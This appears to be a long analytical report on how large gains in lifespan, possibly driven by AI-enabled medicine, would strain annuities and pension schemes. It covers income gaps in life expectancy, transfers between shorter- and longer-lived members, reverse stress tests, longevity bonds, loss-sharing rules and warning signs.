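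Americans bought a record $464 billion of annuities in 2025. Many buyers use the contracts only as savings accounts, so the sales aren't evidence that Americans are preparing for longer lives.

Insurers would have a more serious problem if some customers knew they were likely to live longer than others, because the people who expect to cost an insurer the most are the keenest to buy. Economists call this adverse selection. If 10% of 65-year-olds took a drug that added ten years to their lives, and they were four times as likely as everyone else to buy an annuity, they would make up 31% of buyers, and the average annuity would cost the insurer 317,000 instead of 288,000.

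If the insurer raised its price to 317,000, people not taking the drug would pay 10% more than their annuities were expected to cost the insurer. If half of them then decided not to buy, drug users would make up 47% of buyers and the average cost would rise again, to 332,000. The price could keep rising until almost all buyers were taking the drug.

Insurers could slow this process by asking about treatments, just as some already pay higher incomes to people in poor health. But a customer could buy the annuity first and start the drug a month later. To protect themselves fully, insurers would have to charge every customer as if they were going to take the drug. People who couldn't afford it, or for whom it didn't work, would then pay for ten years of income they were unlikely to receive.

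## Who gains and who loses

State and workplace pensions already transfer money from people who die early to people who live long. Under a scheme that pays everyone by the same formula, people who live longer receive more in total, and richer people tend to live longer. A breakthrough in extending life could slightly shrink this transfer or more than double it, depending on who gets the treatment.

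### The gap before any breakthrough

*The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States, 2001-2014* (Chetty, Stepner and colleagues, 2016) uses 1.4 billion tax records and government death records to estimate that, at age 40, the richest 1% of American men can expect to live 14.6 years longer than the poorest 1%. For women the gap is 10.1 years. Between 2001 and 2014, life expectancy rose by 2.3 years for men and 2.9 for women in the top 5% of incomes. In the bottom 5%, it rose by 0.3 years for men and hardly at all for women. The National Academies' *The Growing Gap in Life Expectancy by Income* (2015) also describes a gap that has widened in recent decades.

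The gap in life expectancy is smaller at 65, because some of the deaths behind it happen before pension age. *How the Growing Gap in Life Expectancy May Affect Retirement Benefits* (Auerbach, Charles and colleagues, 2017) cites a study of Social Security records that measured the gap at 65. The better-paid half of workers born in 1913 could expect to live half a year longer at that age than the lower-paid half, and the difference grew to 4.6 years for workers born in 1941.

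Europe's welfare states have not prevented the same trend. *The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades* (Hagen, Laun and colleagues, 2025) finds that the gap in life expectancy between men at the top and bottom of the income scale grew from 3.5 years in the 1960s to 10.9 in the 2010s. For women it grew from 3.8 years in the 1970s to 8.6 in the 2010s. The gap widened throughout, even though Sweden pays for health care through taxes and its incomes became more equal until about 1990. In Denmark, men in the top quarter of incomes were living 10.9 years longer than those in the bottom quarter by 2023, and women 7.3 years longer, according to the review *Life Expectancy, Retirement Age, and Pension Wealth* (Sousa Duarte, Hougaard Jensen and Maurer, 2025).

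Not every measure shows the gap between rich and poor widening. Auerbach and colleagues mention research finding that poor American counties narrowed the gap with rich ones in life expectancy at birth, though not at age 50. The OECD calls the evidence on trends mixed. More recent American work, such as *Ten Americas* (Dwyer-Lindgren, Baumann and colleagues, 2024), follows life expectancy up to 2021 but divides people mainly by county and race, so it can't be used to update the income figures.

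### How equal pensions become unequal

*Swimming with Wealthy Sharks* (Milevsky, 2018) explains the transfer with two neighbours, Simon and Heather, who have paid the same contributions and each retire at 65 on $25,000 a year. Simon is ill and will live 10 more years, while Heather will live 30. At 3% interest, his pension is worth about $213,000 and hers about $487,000. If the scheme balances its books, each must have paid in $350,000, so Simon has given Heather about $137,000.

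Most state pensions are designed to favour low earners, for instance by replacing a larger share of their wages. The longer lives of high earners can cancel this out. Auerbach and colleagues simulated what American men can expect to receive after age 50 from Social Security, Medicare and the main programmes for people who are disabled or poor. Among men born in 1930, the richest and poorest fifths could expect about the same total. The rich could expect more from Social Security, and the poor more from disability benefits and Medicaid.

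The richest fifth of American men born in 1960 can expect $130,000 more in lifetime benefits than the poorest fifth, in 2009 dollars. The projected gap in life expectancy at 50 between these groups is almost 13 years, up from 5 for men born in 1930. Between the two cohorts, life expectancy at 50 rises by seven or eight years for the top two-fifths of earners and by little or nothing for the bottom two-fifths. These projections assume that Congress keeps paying full benefits after the trust funds run out. They are still a useful precedent for a breakthrough that reaches only the well-off, because in them a gain of seven or eight years among high earners, spread over thirty years, is enough to turn roughly equal lifetime benefits into clearly unequal ones.

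European studies find similar effects, according to Sousa Duarte and colleagues. Germany's state pension becomes regressive once researchers allow for differences in lifespan. In France, richer men live long enough to offset the pension formula's tilt towards the poor. Even in Denmark, where the state pension depends little on past earnings, middle-class men receive 26% more over their lives than the least affluent, and only the top 30% receive less.

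Whether this is unfair depends on what a pension is for. The National Academies panel asked whether groups whose lives lengthen more should also get larger lifetime benefits. People rarely ask this about national defence, which also benefits them for as long as they live. The question matters more for pensions because people pay for them decades before they collect, and many who pay in full die early.

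### Two groups and one breakthrough

Suppose a scheme has two equally large groups of members, one with a life expectancy at 65 of 17 more years and the other of 23. Milevsky estimates roughly these figures for American men at the 10th and 60th percentiles of income. Everyone has paid the same contributions and receives 20,000 a year from 65. The calculation uses the same Gompertz curve and 3% discount rate as before, with a different modal age at death for each group.

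The table compares a breakthrough that adds ten years to everyone's life with one that reaches only the longer-lived group. The last column shows how much each shorter-lived member pays towards the pensions of the longer-lived, if contributions cover the whole cost.

| Who lives ten years longer | Value of pension, shorter-lived group | Value of pension, longer-lived group | Transfer per person |
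|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 254,000 | 318,000 | 32,000 |
| Both groups | 355,000 (+40%) | 404,000 (+27%) | 25,000 |
| Only the longer-lived | 254,000 (no change) | 404,000 (+27%) | 75,000 |

A breakthrough that gives everyone ten more years makes the scheme slightly fairer, because ten years is a larger proportional increase on 17 years of payments than on 23. The shorter-lived group's extra payments also come sooner, so discounting reduces them less. If only the longer-lived group benefits, the transfer to it from the shorter-lived group more than doubles. If the scheme covered the cost by cutting pensions instead of raising contributions, everyone would lose 13% of their income, including people whose lives had not been extended.

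Raising the pension age has a similar effect. The next table shows the results of a rise from 65 to 72, which is roughly what would balance a pay-as-you-go system after a ten-year gain in lifespan. Before the breakthrough, the two groups could expect to draw a pension for 17 and 23 years.

| Who lives ten years longer | Retirement lost, shorter-lived group | Retirement lost, longer-lived group | Years on a pension afterwards |
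|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 25% | 21% | 20 and 26 |
| Only the longer-lived | 39% | 21% | 10 and 26 |

If everyone lives longer, both the longer-lived and shorter-lived groups still get about three more years on a pension than before. If only the longer-lived group gains years, the shorter-lived lose 39% of their retirement, and one in seven of them would die between 65 and 72 without collecting any pension.

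A rule that follows average life expectancy would reduce this effect, because if half the members gain ten years and the rest gain none, the average rises by only five. The pension age would then rise by about three and a half years, and the shorter-lived group would still lose 20% of their retirement because other people were living longer.

These figures leave out the value of being alive. The previous section cited an estimate that a 60-year-old American would pay about $379,000 for slower ageing that added one year of life. By that standard, the shorter-lived group would lose far more by missing the treatment than the extra 43,000 each of them would transfer. Extending the treatment to them would add 101,000 per person to the scheme's costs, so a finance ministry that looked only at pensions would count it as a loss, despite the longer lives.

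### Why poorer people may still want to share a pool

Milevsky finds that poorer people are usually better off in a pool than with their own savings, even if pooling costs them money. This is because the pool insures them against living unexpectedly long, and they need that insurance more than rich people do.

Poorer people's lifespans are harder to predict. At 50, American men with the lowest incomes die at a rate of 12.5 per 1,000 a year, compared with 1.1 for those with the highest. But their death rate rises by only 5.6% with each year of age, compared with 10% for the richest. Deaths among the poor are therefore spread over a wider range of ages. At 65, the standard deviation of remaining years of life is 61% of the average for the poorest men and 39% for the richest.

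Milevsky measures the benefit of pooling by asking how much more savings someone without an annuity would need to be as well off as someone with one. His formula is:

$$1+\delta = \frac{1}{A}\left(\frac{a(65-b\ln\gamma)^{\gamma}}{a(65)}\right)^{1/(\gamma-1)}$$

Here δ is the extra savings needed, as a fraction. *A* is the annuity factor that everyone in the pool pays, and *a*(65) is the factor that would be fair for this person. The number γ measures how much they dislike risk, *b* is the spread of ages at death, and *a*(65 − *b* ln γ) is the factor for a younger person with the same life table. With γ set to 3, the results for American men are:

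| Income | Benefit if pooled with similar people | Benefit if everyone pays the middle-income price |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 84% | 38% |
| Middle | 51% | 51% |
| Highest | 33% | 70% |

The poorest men lose more than half the benefit of sharing a pool when they have to pay the middle-income price, but they would still need 38% more savings to do as well alone. In the two-group example, the formula gives a benefit of 41% today for the shorter-lived group. That would fall to 23% if a breakthrough added ten years to the lives of only the longer-lived group. It would disappear only if the shorter-lived group had to pay almost the full price of a longer-lived person's annuity.

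These results assume that people have no other lifetime income, which is reasonable when judging a state pension that provides most of a poor retiree's income. They are less useful for judging whether the same person should buy an annuity on top of it. Milevsky reports that the benefit is barely positive for people with low incomes, large existing pensions and less fear of risk, and that an insurer's charges could cancel it. He also extrapolates death rates after age 63 from those at younger ages.

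### Who would get the treatment

Swedish data offer some of the best evidence on whether medical progress reaches the poor. Hagen and colleagues divided the fall in deaths before 75 by whether doctors could treat the cause, healthier living or public health measures could prevent it, or both. Gains from purely treatable causes were almost equal in the richest and poorest quarters of the population, but the rich gained much more from preventable ones. In 1968, for example, men in the poorest fifth were slightly less likely to smoke than men in the richest. By 2017, their odds of smoking were more than four times as high.

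How evenly the gains were shared also depended on the disease. Between 1970 and 2021, falling deaths from circulatory disease added 0.85 years to the lives of the poorest quarter of women and 0.71 to those of the richest. Falling deaths from cancer added only 0.06 years for the poorest and 0.37 for the richest. Cheap blood pressure pills may have helped to spread the circulatory gains so widely, though the study doesn't isolate their effect. Among men, however, the richest quarter gained more from both declines.

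People would have to start taking an anti-ageing drug while they felt well and keep taking it for decades. Uptake might therefore be unequal, as it is for other preventive measures, even if the health service paid for the drug. Faragher and Coughlan are more hopeful in the IFoA's *Longevity Bulletin*. They note that healthy habits have spread mainly among people who were already well-off or health-conscious, and suggest that drugs could succeed where advice has failed. They also cite research linking the biological mechanisms of ageing to the poor health of disadvantaged groups, who might therefore have more to gain from such drugs.

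Statins show how equal access could narrow the gap. The earlier finding that a few men gain years from them while most gain nothing comes from a simulation in *Distribution of lifespan gain from primary prevention intervention* (Finegold, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2016). The simulation put thousands of identical men through the same chance events twice, once with the drug and once without, and compared when each man died. Because the men differed only by chance, neither they nor an insurer could have known in advance who would benefit, and a risk pool handles that kind of inequality well.

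In the same simulation, men with twice the average risk of heart disease and stroke gained 12 months on average instead of 7, because more of them benefited. Poorer people die more often from these diseases, so they would gain more than the rich if both groups took statins at the same rate. A drug against ageing could also benefit poorer people more, but only if they took it.

Price would probably delay access more than prevent it, at least for pills as cheap to make as the first senolytics. If the shorter-lived group in the two-group example had to wait ten years for a patented drug to become cheap, someone who was 65 when it appeared would still gain 6.4 of the ten extra years on average. But nearly a quarter of the group would die before the price fell. A treatment that needed specialist clinics and regular monitoring might never become cheap.

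GLP-1 drugs are expected to have a modest effect on death rates, and they will be an early test of how gains in lifespan are shared between income groups. The British government's ten-year health plan promises new services that give people early access to the drugs. Pension schemes would need to know how many people in each income group start treatment and are still on it years later, not just the total number of prescriptions. The *Longevity Bulletin* gives no such breakdown.

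### Guarantees, savings pots and shareholders

Besides income, outcomes would depend on whether and when people buy an annuity. Two 65-year-olds with the same savings could end up with very different incomes if one bought an annuity shortly before insurers recognised a breakthrough and the other bought one afterwards. In the earlier Gompertz example, the later buyer would get about a quarter less each year for life. Someone who drew on their savings instead of buying an annuity would face similar pressure on their income, but could adjust gradually and leave less to their heirs.

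An annuity holder's gain from living longer comes from the insurer's shareholders, who would have to find another 93,000 for an annuity of 20,000 a year. With a workplace pension, the loss falls on the employer's shareholders, and perhaps on its workers if the company holds down wages to pay for the scheme. Shareholders can lose no more than their investment, and any further cost passes to compensation funds, taxpayers or the pensioners themselves. Many people with pension pots own shares in these companies through their investment funds, so they could pay for other people's guarantees as well as for their own longer lives.

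Guarantees also favour older people over younger ones. Most private defined benefit schemes in Britain are closed to new members, so older people hold most of the guaranteed pensions, while younger workers mostly have individual savings pots. State pensions add to the imbalance. Under the Danish-style rule described earlier, someone who had just retired when the breakthrough began would collect about nine more years of pension and pay nothing extra. With a pension of half the average wage, those years would be worth four and a half years of average wages.

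A 20-year-old starting work at the same time would pay extra contributions worth about two years' wages over their career and retire at 72. They would then draw a pension for about three years longer than without the breakthrough, and those extra payments would be worth one and a half years' wages. Faster wage growth from AI could more than make up the difference, and the 20-year-old would also live ten years longer. But most of the financial gain would go to people who had already stopped work.

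### Ways to correct the balance

According to Sousa Duarte and colleagues, no country's pension system explicitly adjusts for differences in life expectancy between social groups. In the two-group example, the shorter-lived group would currently need 25% more income each year to make both pensions equally valuable. That figure would fall to 14% after a breakthrough that reached everyone, but rise to 59% if only the longer-lived group benefited.

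The simplest way to compensate low earners for their shorter average lives is a more progressive formula, which gives them a larger pension for each unit they contribute. Charging high earners higher contributions has much the same effect. Auerbach and colleagues tested several common proposals for Social Security and found that a number of them would help poorer people relative to richer ones, but the effects were small compared with those of the widening gap in life expectancy. Income is also an imperfect guide to lifespan, since some low earners live to 100.

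Several governments instead let people with long careers retire early, on the theory that those who started work young have harder jobs and shorter lives. In Germany, however, people with long careers are often healthier and live longer, while many of those with short careers stopped working because they were ill. Making the early pension less generous would discourage healthy people from taking it, but would also give less help to those who need it. A Swedish study suggests it would be better to pay more for a long career without letting anyone retire earlier, because among people who retire at the same age, those with shorter careers tend to be richer.

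Disability pensions directly target people who can't keep working. Their weakness is the medical test, which deters some genuine applicants as well as false ones. Sousa Duarte and colleagues suggest making the test less strict as people approach pension age, when a mistaken award costs less. Studies of past increases in the pension age find more people on disability benefits afterwards, mostly because existing claimants stay on them longer, but the reforms still save money overall. Those reforms started from fairly low pension ages, so they are weak evidence about a rise to 72.

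Another approach is to pool people with similar lifespans, for example by industry. At 65, Dutch men who worked in transport can expect to live 14.7 more years and those who worked in teaching 18.3. Under a 2024 proposal, the state would pay each occupational fund a lump sum for every retiree, equal to the value of an average state pension, and the fund would decide what income it could afford. In the two-group example, the shorter-lived group would get about 22,500 a year and the longer-lived about 18,000. If only the longer-lived group then gained ten years, and the state raised the lump sum to match the new average, the shorter-lived group's income would rise to 25,900 and the longer-lived group's would fall to 16,300.

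This would remove the transfer, but the state would have to borrow to pay the lump sums upfront. It could also hurt people who live long but aren't rich. Women tend to outlive men and to have smaller pensions, and in France their longer lives noticeably narrow the gap between men's and women's lifetime pensions. A fund for a mostly female, low-paid occupation might have to cut its members' incomes because they lived longer than average.

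Most of these corrections leave out private wealth, which lets people retire early even if the pension age rises. When Denmark raised its pension age, people with small pension savings increased their work more than people with large ones. In Britain, the richest fifth are now more likely than people of average wealth to retire early. Sousa Duarte and colleagues recommend raising the age at which people can draw on private pensions in step with the state pension age. That would stop some of the better-off from retiring early, but not those with enough savings outside a pension.

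## What governments and funds can prepare before the evidence is in

AI may add one year to life after 65, or ten, or too little to measure, and nobody can say when. Funds and governments can still judge a precaution by what it costs if people do not live longer and what it saves in the fast-gain and breakthrough scenarios. Dynan and colleagues similarly argue that, for budgets, uncertainty about AI makes policies that work in many scenarios especially valuable. Planning, new contracts and legal groundwork mostly do well by this standard, while raising pension ages or cutting pensions does badly unless the evidence of longer lives is already strong.

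### Stress tests and breaking points

Most stress tests take the size of the shock from past data. *Still Living with Mortality* (Blake, Cairns and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that a lasting shock typically changes the yearly rate of mortality improvement by 0.8 percentage points. It also describes an extreme case two and a half times as large, which would add 10–12.5% to pension liabilities, or $6–10 trillion worldwide. The fast gain is slightly larger than that extreme case, and the breakthrough is more than five times as large.

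Testers could instead start from possible medical advances. Woo's essay for the Society of Actuaries describes a framework that sorts the causes of longer life into five classes, including drug discovery, regenerative medicine and the biology of ageing. Testers can then consider how a success in each class would change death rates, even if nothing like it has happened before, though they would still be guessing how likely it is.

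A reverse stress test starts from failure and works back to the number of added years that would cause it, so it doesn't require probabilities. Bank regulators adopted the method after the 2008 financial crisis. The table applies it to examples from earlier sections.

| Payer | What counts as failure | Added years at 65 that would cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Annuity insurer with 185% of its required capital | Capital falls below the requirement | 1.6 |
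| The same insurer | Capital runs out | 3.5 |
| Employer scheme with a funding ratio of 122% | Assets fall below the pensions owed | About 6 |
| Pay-as-you-go state pension | Contributions exceed 25% of wages | 2.5 |

The test takes actuaries a few weeks. It saves money only if someone acts on the result, for example by keeping a surplus in the scheme or choosing a reinsurer that also sells a lot of life insurance. Insurers should repeat the test assuming their reinsurers fail, since a breakthrough would cause losses at all of them at once. Holding enough capital to survive ten added years of life would make annuities far too expensive, so preparing for a breakthrough means planning who would bear the loss.

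### Annuities that adjust to national death rates

An insurer could write a formula into its annuity contracts that lowers every customer's income if the whole population lives longer than forecast. The insurer would still bear the risk that an individual customer outlives the average. This would work much like a collective pension, except that the insurer would also absorb chance differences between its customers' lifespans and the population's.

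In return, the customer should get a higher starting income. *Sharing Longevity Risk* (Blake, Boardman and Cairns, 2014) reports an industry estimate that British annuities would be worth about 3% less because insurers could not hedge systematic longevity risk. If an insurer passed on the whole 3%, an annuity of 20,000 a year would start at 20,600.

| Yearly income from 65 | No added gain | Slow gain | Fast gain | Breakthrough |
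|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed annuity | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 17,500 |
| Linked annuity | 20,600 | 19,900 | 18,700 | 16,000 |

The guaranteed annuity falls to 17,500 because the insurer in the example becomes insolvent and has to cut payments by 13%. Buyers of the linked annuity do better only if life expectancy exceeds the forecast by less than about ten months, which makes it a poor choice for people with little other income.

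A better contract might guarantee the full income until longer lives had added 12% to its cost, and only then reduce payments. Customers would get 20,000 in the first three columns and about 17,500 after a breakthrough, the same as with the insolvent insurer. But the cut would come early and fall equally on everyone, instead of after years of full payments and legal argument. Insurers today hold no capital against a shock that large, so customers could expect almost no extra income for accepting the clause.

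The formula for adjusting annuity payments must use revised forecasts as well as actual deaths, because adjusting only for deaths makes the largest cuts fall on people in their nineties. An independent body would have to publish the forecasts, since an insurer that wrote its own could lower its customers' incomes at will.

### Government longevity bonds

Blake, Boardman and Cairns want governments to take on part of the risk by selling longevity bonds. The payments on a longevity bond shrink as a chosen group of people dies, and there is no lump sum at the end, whereas an ordinary bond pays fixed interest and then returns the sum lent. If the group is men aged 65 and the base payment is £100, each payment is £100 multiplied by the share of those men still alive.

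Payments would start when the men reached 75, because forecasts up to that age are fairly reliable. They would end at 105 with a final sum for the few still living. In the Gompertz example, the payment at 90 would be £33 on the current forecast and £68 after a breakthrough. A pension fund holding the bond would therefore receive more money when it had more pensions to pay.

To price the bond, Blake and colleagues simulated 10,000 possible futures. In about 1% of them, the payments were worth at least £111.73 for every £100 expected. They treated the extra £11.73 as capital that a very safe private issuer would have to hold, recalculated it for each later year, and charged 2% a year on it. The charges add up to a premium of £3.20. The premium rises to £15.10 for a bond that pays only from age 90, because forecasts for those ages are much less certain.

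The next table compares those premiums with the value of £100 of expected payments in the Gompertz example, discounted at 3%.

| Payments start at | Premium | Value after fast gain | Value after breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | £3.20 | £123 | £162 |
| 90 | £15.10 | £217 | £396 |

Both premiums would roughly cover a 5% chance of a breakthrough and nothing else. Taxpayers would make money on average if the chance were lower and lose if it were higher.

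### Why earlier bonds failed

The European Investment Bank's attempt in 2004 shows how hard a longevity bond is to sell. The Actuary's *Striking the Right Note* (2017) lists the reasons. The payments depended on the survival of a single group of 65-year-old men, while pension schemes also have women and older members. The payments also did not rise with inflation. Buyers had to put up a lot of money for the protection, and could not tell whether the premium of 0.2 percentage points a year was fair. At £540 million, the issue was too small for regular trading, but the only reinsurer willing to back it would not cover more. Schemes' advisers also preferred insurance contracts that removed the whole risk.

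MacMinn and Brockett reject the usual explanations for poor sales of longevity bonds, which are bad design and pricing. They blame moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else would bear part of the loss. Chile offers some support for this view. Blake and colleagues noted in 2018 that annuity providers there have no reason to hedge because the government in effect stands behind them. If moral hazard is the main problem, a better-designed bond would still sell poorly unless regulators rewarded insurers for holding it or made them hedge.

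In 2010, Swiss Re sold a bond tied to longevity, worth only $50 million. Investors stood to lose money if death rates among older English and Welsh men fell much faster than those among middle-aged American men. A treatment that helped both groups equally would not have triggered a loss.

### Whether the state should take on more of this risk

Critics object that governments already carry too much longevity risk. At the end of 2010, British state and public-sector pensions came to about £5 trillion. Blake and colleagues reply that the state would earn a premium, collect more tax from healthier workers, and could raise the pension age if people lived longer. The last argument is weak in the case of a breakthrough, because a later pension age saves nothing on people who have already retired, and governments often back down from raising it.

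Blake and colleagues also answer two objections that other economists have raised to government longevity bonds. Kevin Dowd argued in 2003 that private markets could spread the risk internationally and needed only time. More than twenty years later, reinsurance has grown, but investors outside the insurance industry still hold very little longevity risk. Jeffrey Brown and Peter Orszag accepted in 2006 that only a government can share the risk with future generations, but doubted that it would do so fairly, because older people, unlike the unborn, can vote. Blake and colleagues reply that today's pensioners already get this insurance free and that the bonds would make them pay for it.

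This argument depends mostly on the size of the bond issue. In *Why the UK needs longevity bonds*, Blake suggests that £30 billion would be enough to create a market and a price, which is about 1% of the £2.8 trillion debt that the UK Debt Management Office (2026) reports. After a breakthrough, bonds with payments starting at age 75 would cost taxpayers an extra £19 billion and cover only about 6% of the roughly £300 billion added to private schemes' liabilities. An issue large enough to protect every scheme would put the state in the position that critics of the bonds fear.

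Even a small issue of longevity bonds would be useful, because its price would show how likely investors think longer lives are. But Britain has never sold a longevity bond, and demand may be falling. Stapleton (2026), in *Planned issuance of long-dated and index-linked gilts falls as DB demand drops*, reports that the government is selling fewer long-term bonds because pension schemes want fewer of them.

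### Sharing a large shock by a rule agreed in advance

People can agree more easily on how to split a loss before they know who will suffer it. One rule, named after the economist Richard Musgrave, keeps pensions at a fixed proportion of workers' take-home pay, so a loss reduces both by the same percentage.

In the 45-year example, a breakthrough would raise contributions from 22% to 30% of wages and lower the pension from 50% to 45% of the average wage, so workers and pensioners would each lose 10% of their income. If workers covered the whole cost, they would lose 14%, and if pensioners did, they would lose 33%. Covering a third of the extra cost from general taxation would reduce each group's loss to 6.7%. After the fast gain, each group would lose 3.6% without help from general taxation.

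Such a rule costs nothing if lives do not lengthen. Unlike most of the automatic rules described earlier, it also applies to people who have already retired. It would need to include a minimum pension, because a 10% cut is much harder on someone with no savings. Politicians could still suspend it, but they would then have to say who should pay instead.

A government could shorten the delay in raising pension ages by giving conditional notice. It might announce now that the age will rise in fifteen years, but only if life expectancy at 65 has increased by a stated amount by then. The notice period would already have run by the time the gain was confirmed.

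### Legal limits on cutting pensions

The law protects pensions already earned much more strongly than those still to be earned. Britain's Pensions Act 1995 stops workplace schemes from reducing earned pensions without members' consent, with narrow exceptions. American federal law gives earned pensions in private schemes similar protection. Some states go further for their own employees. In 2015 the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a law that would have reduced public pensions, because the state constitution forbids such cuts.

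Bankruptcy can override this protection. Detroit's general city retirees took a 4.5% cut in 2014, and most also lost their yearly increases. State pensions have weaker protection. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no contractual right to Social Security, so Congress can change it. The European Court of Human Rights treats pension rights as property, but it ruled that cuts in Greece and Portugal during their debt crises were proportionate.

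A workplace scheme can therefore apply a sharing rule freely only to pensions that members earn after the scheme adopts it. If someone earns a pension evenly over 40 years and the scheme adopts the rule ten years before they retire, the rule covers only a quarter of that pension. Waiting for proof of a breakthrough would leave most of the promised pension outside the rule, so schemes that still admit new members have a strong reason to write one soon.

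### Taxing or owning capital

Pension contributions come from wages, but much of the new income from AI may go to the owners of capital. Keeping both pensions and contribution rates unchanged after a breakthrough would require extra revenue worth 11% of wages. If wages make up 60% of national income, that revenue equals 6.7% of national income and would require a 17% tax on all capital income. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, where labour's share falls to 45%, a tax of about 9% would raise the same 11% of wages. The fast gain would require a tax of about 6% at today's labour and capital shares.

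A legislature could prepare for longer lifespans by allowing pension funds to draw on a broad tax and setting its rate at zero until they need the money. This would cost little in advance. Once the rate rose, though, the tax might discourage investment or push it abroad, and pensions would have to compete with health care and support for displaced workers for the revenue.

Public ownership of shares would raise money without a new tax. A state fund that owned shares around the world and spent 4% of its value each year would need assets worth 167% of national income to cover a breakthrough. That is more than Americans hold in all their pension plans. The fund would need assets worth 57% of national income to cover the fast gain. Either fund would take decades to build, and taxpayers would have to consume less or borrow more in the meantime. They would still own the shares if lives did not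 lengthen.

Tanya Singh of the International Longevity Centre UK makes a related case for saving earlier in the IFoA's *Longevity Bulletin*. Unfunded pension promises grow as populations age, so moving to a funded system costs more with each year of delay. That holds even without AI, because low birth rates are already ageing the population. But during the switch one generation has to pay for both its parents' pensions and its own, and asset prices may fall when many pensioners sell to a smaller workforce. Shares would also be a poor hedge against longer lives if a cheap old drug extended them before AI raised profits.

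### The case for waiting

Acting early on a gain in lifespan that never comes does harm. In the Gompertz example, raising the pension age from 65 to 72 would shorten the average retirement by a third if people did not live longer, and one person in ten would die between those ages without collecting anything. British annuity buyers have already overpaid once because forecasters expected gains in lifespan that did not happen.

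The next table shows the choice for a collective fund whose members are 65 and receive 20,000 a year. The fund can cut their incomes as soon as it suspects a breakthrough or wait five years for better evidence.

| | Breakthrough happens | Breakthrough does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cut at once | 15,600 for life | 15,600 for five years, then 22,000 |
| Wait five years | 20,000 for five years, then 14,200 | 20,000 for life |

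Delaying the cut costs members 1,400 a year later on if the breakthrough is real, while cutting immediately costs them 4,400 a year for five years if it is not. Survivors get that money back, but 63 of every 1,000 members would die before then. For people as risk-averse as those in Milevsky's pooling calculation, cutting immediately is better only if the chance of the breakthrough is nearly 40% or higher. A smaller cut would make sense at lower odds.

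Waiting is much harder to defend for measures that cost little and take years to arrange. A fund gains almost nothing by delaying a reverse stress test or a sharing rule.

### Warning signs and what they could trigger

Faragher and Coughlan urge institutions to monitor treatments for ageing and prepare responses. The weaker the evidence, the easier the response should be to reverse. The table lists possible triggers in the order they would probably appear.

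| Sign | What would count | Decision it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Trial results | A large trial finds fewer deaths, or later onset of several diseases, in older people | Stop releasing surpluses; buy longevity cover; rerun stress tests |
| Approval | A regulator approves a drug for ageing in general | Limit guarantees on new annuities; start collecting data on use by age and income |
| Uptake | A quarter of people over 65 are still taking it after two years | Raise lifespan forecasts in steps; suspend insurers' dividends; give notice of a later pension age |
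| Death rates in old age | A fall well beyond normal variation, and larger among users | Apply the sharing rule; confirm the later pension age |
| Annuity and reinsurance prices | Prices rise after allowing for interest rates, or reinsurers withdraw | Prepare public lending to guarantee funds; give insurers longer to rebuild capital |

A breakthrough would show up in death rates much sooner than a fast gain would. If the yearly figure normally varies by 2 percentage points, a fall of 11% would stand out within a year or two. Statisticians would need about six years of data for a good chance of telling a 3% trend from the old one. Decisions that depend on death rates would therefore come late in the fast-gain scenario, but a late response does less damage when the change is slower.

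Investors could react to trial results, as they did with the AIDS drugs, and push up the price of protection earlier than expected. A fund that waited for prices to rise could no longer buy protection cheaply, so it has to decide whether to buy based on trial results.

None of the later signs has appeared. The CMI's latest update added only weeks to life expectancy at 65, though Hunt (2026), in *Older people now expected to live longer than previously predicted*, calls it significant for insurers and pension schemes. LCP expects longevity swap prices to rise before buy-in prices if insurers begin to assume longer lives. Reinsurers are still selling cover, for example in the Swiss Re deal that Willard reported in December 2026.
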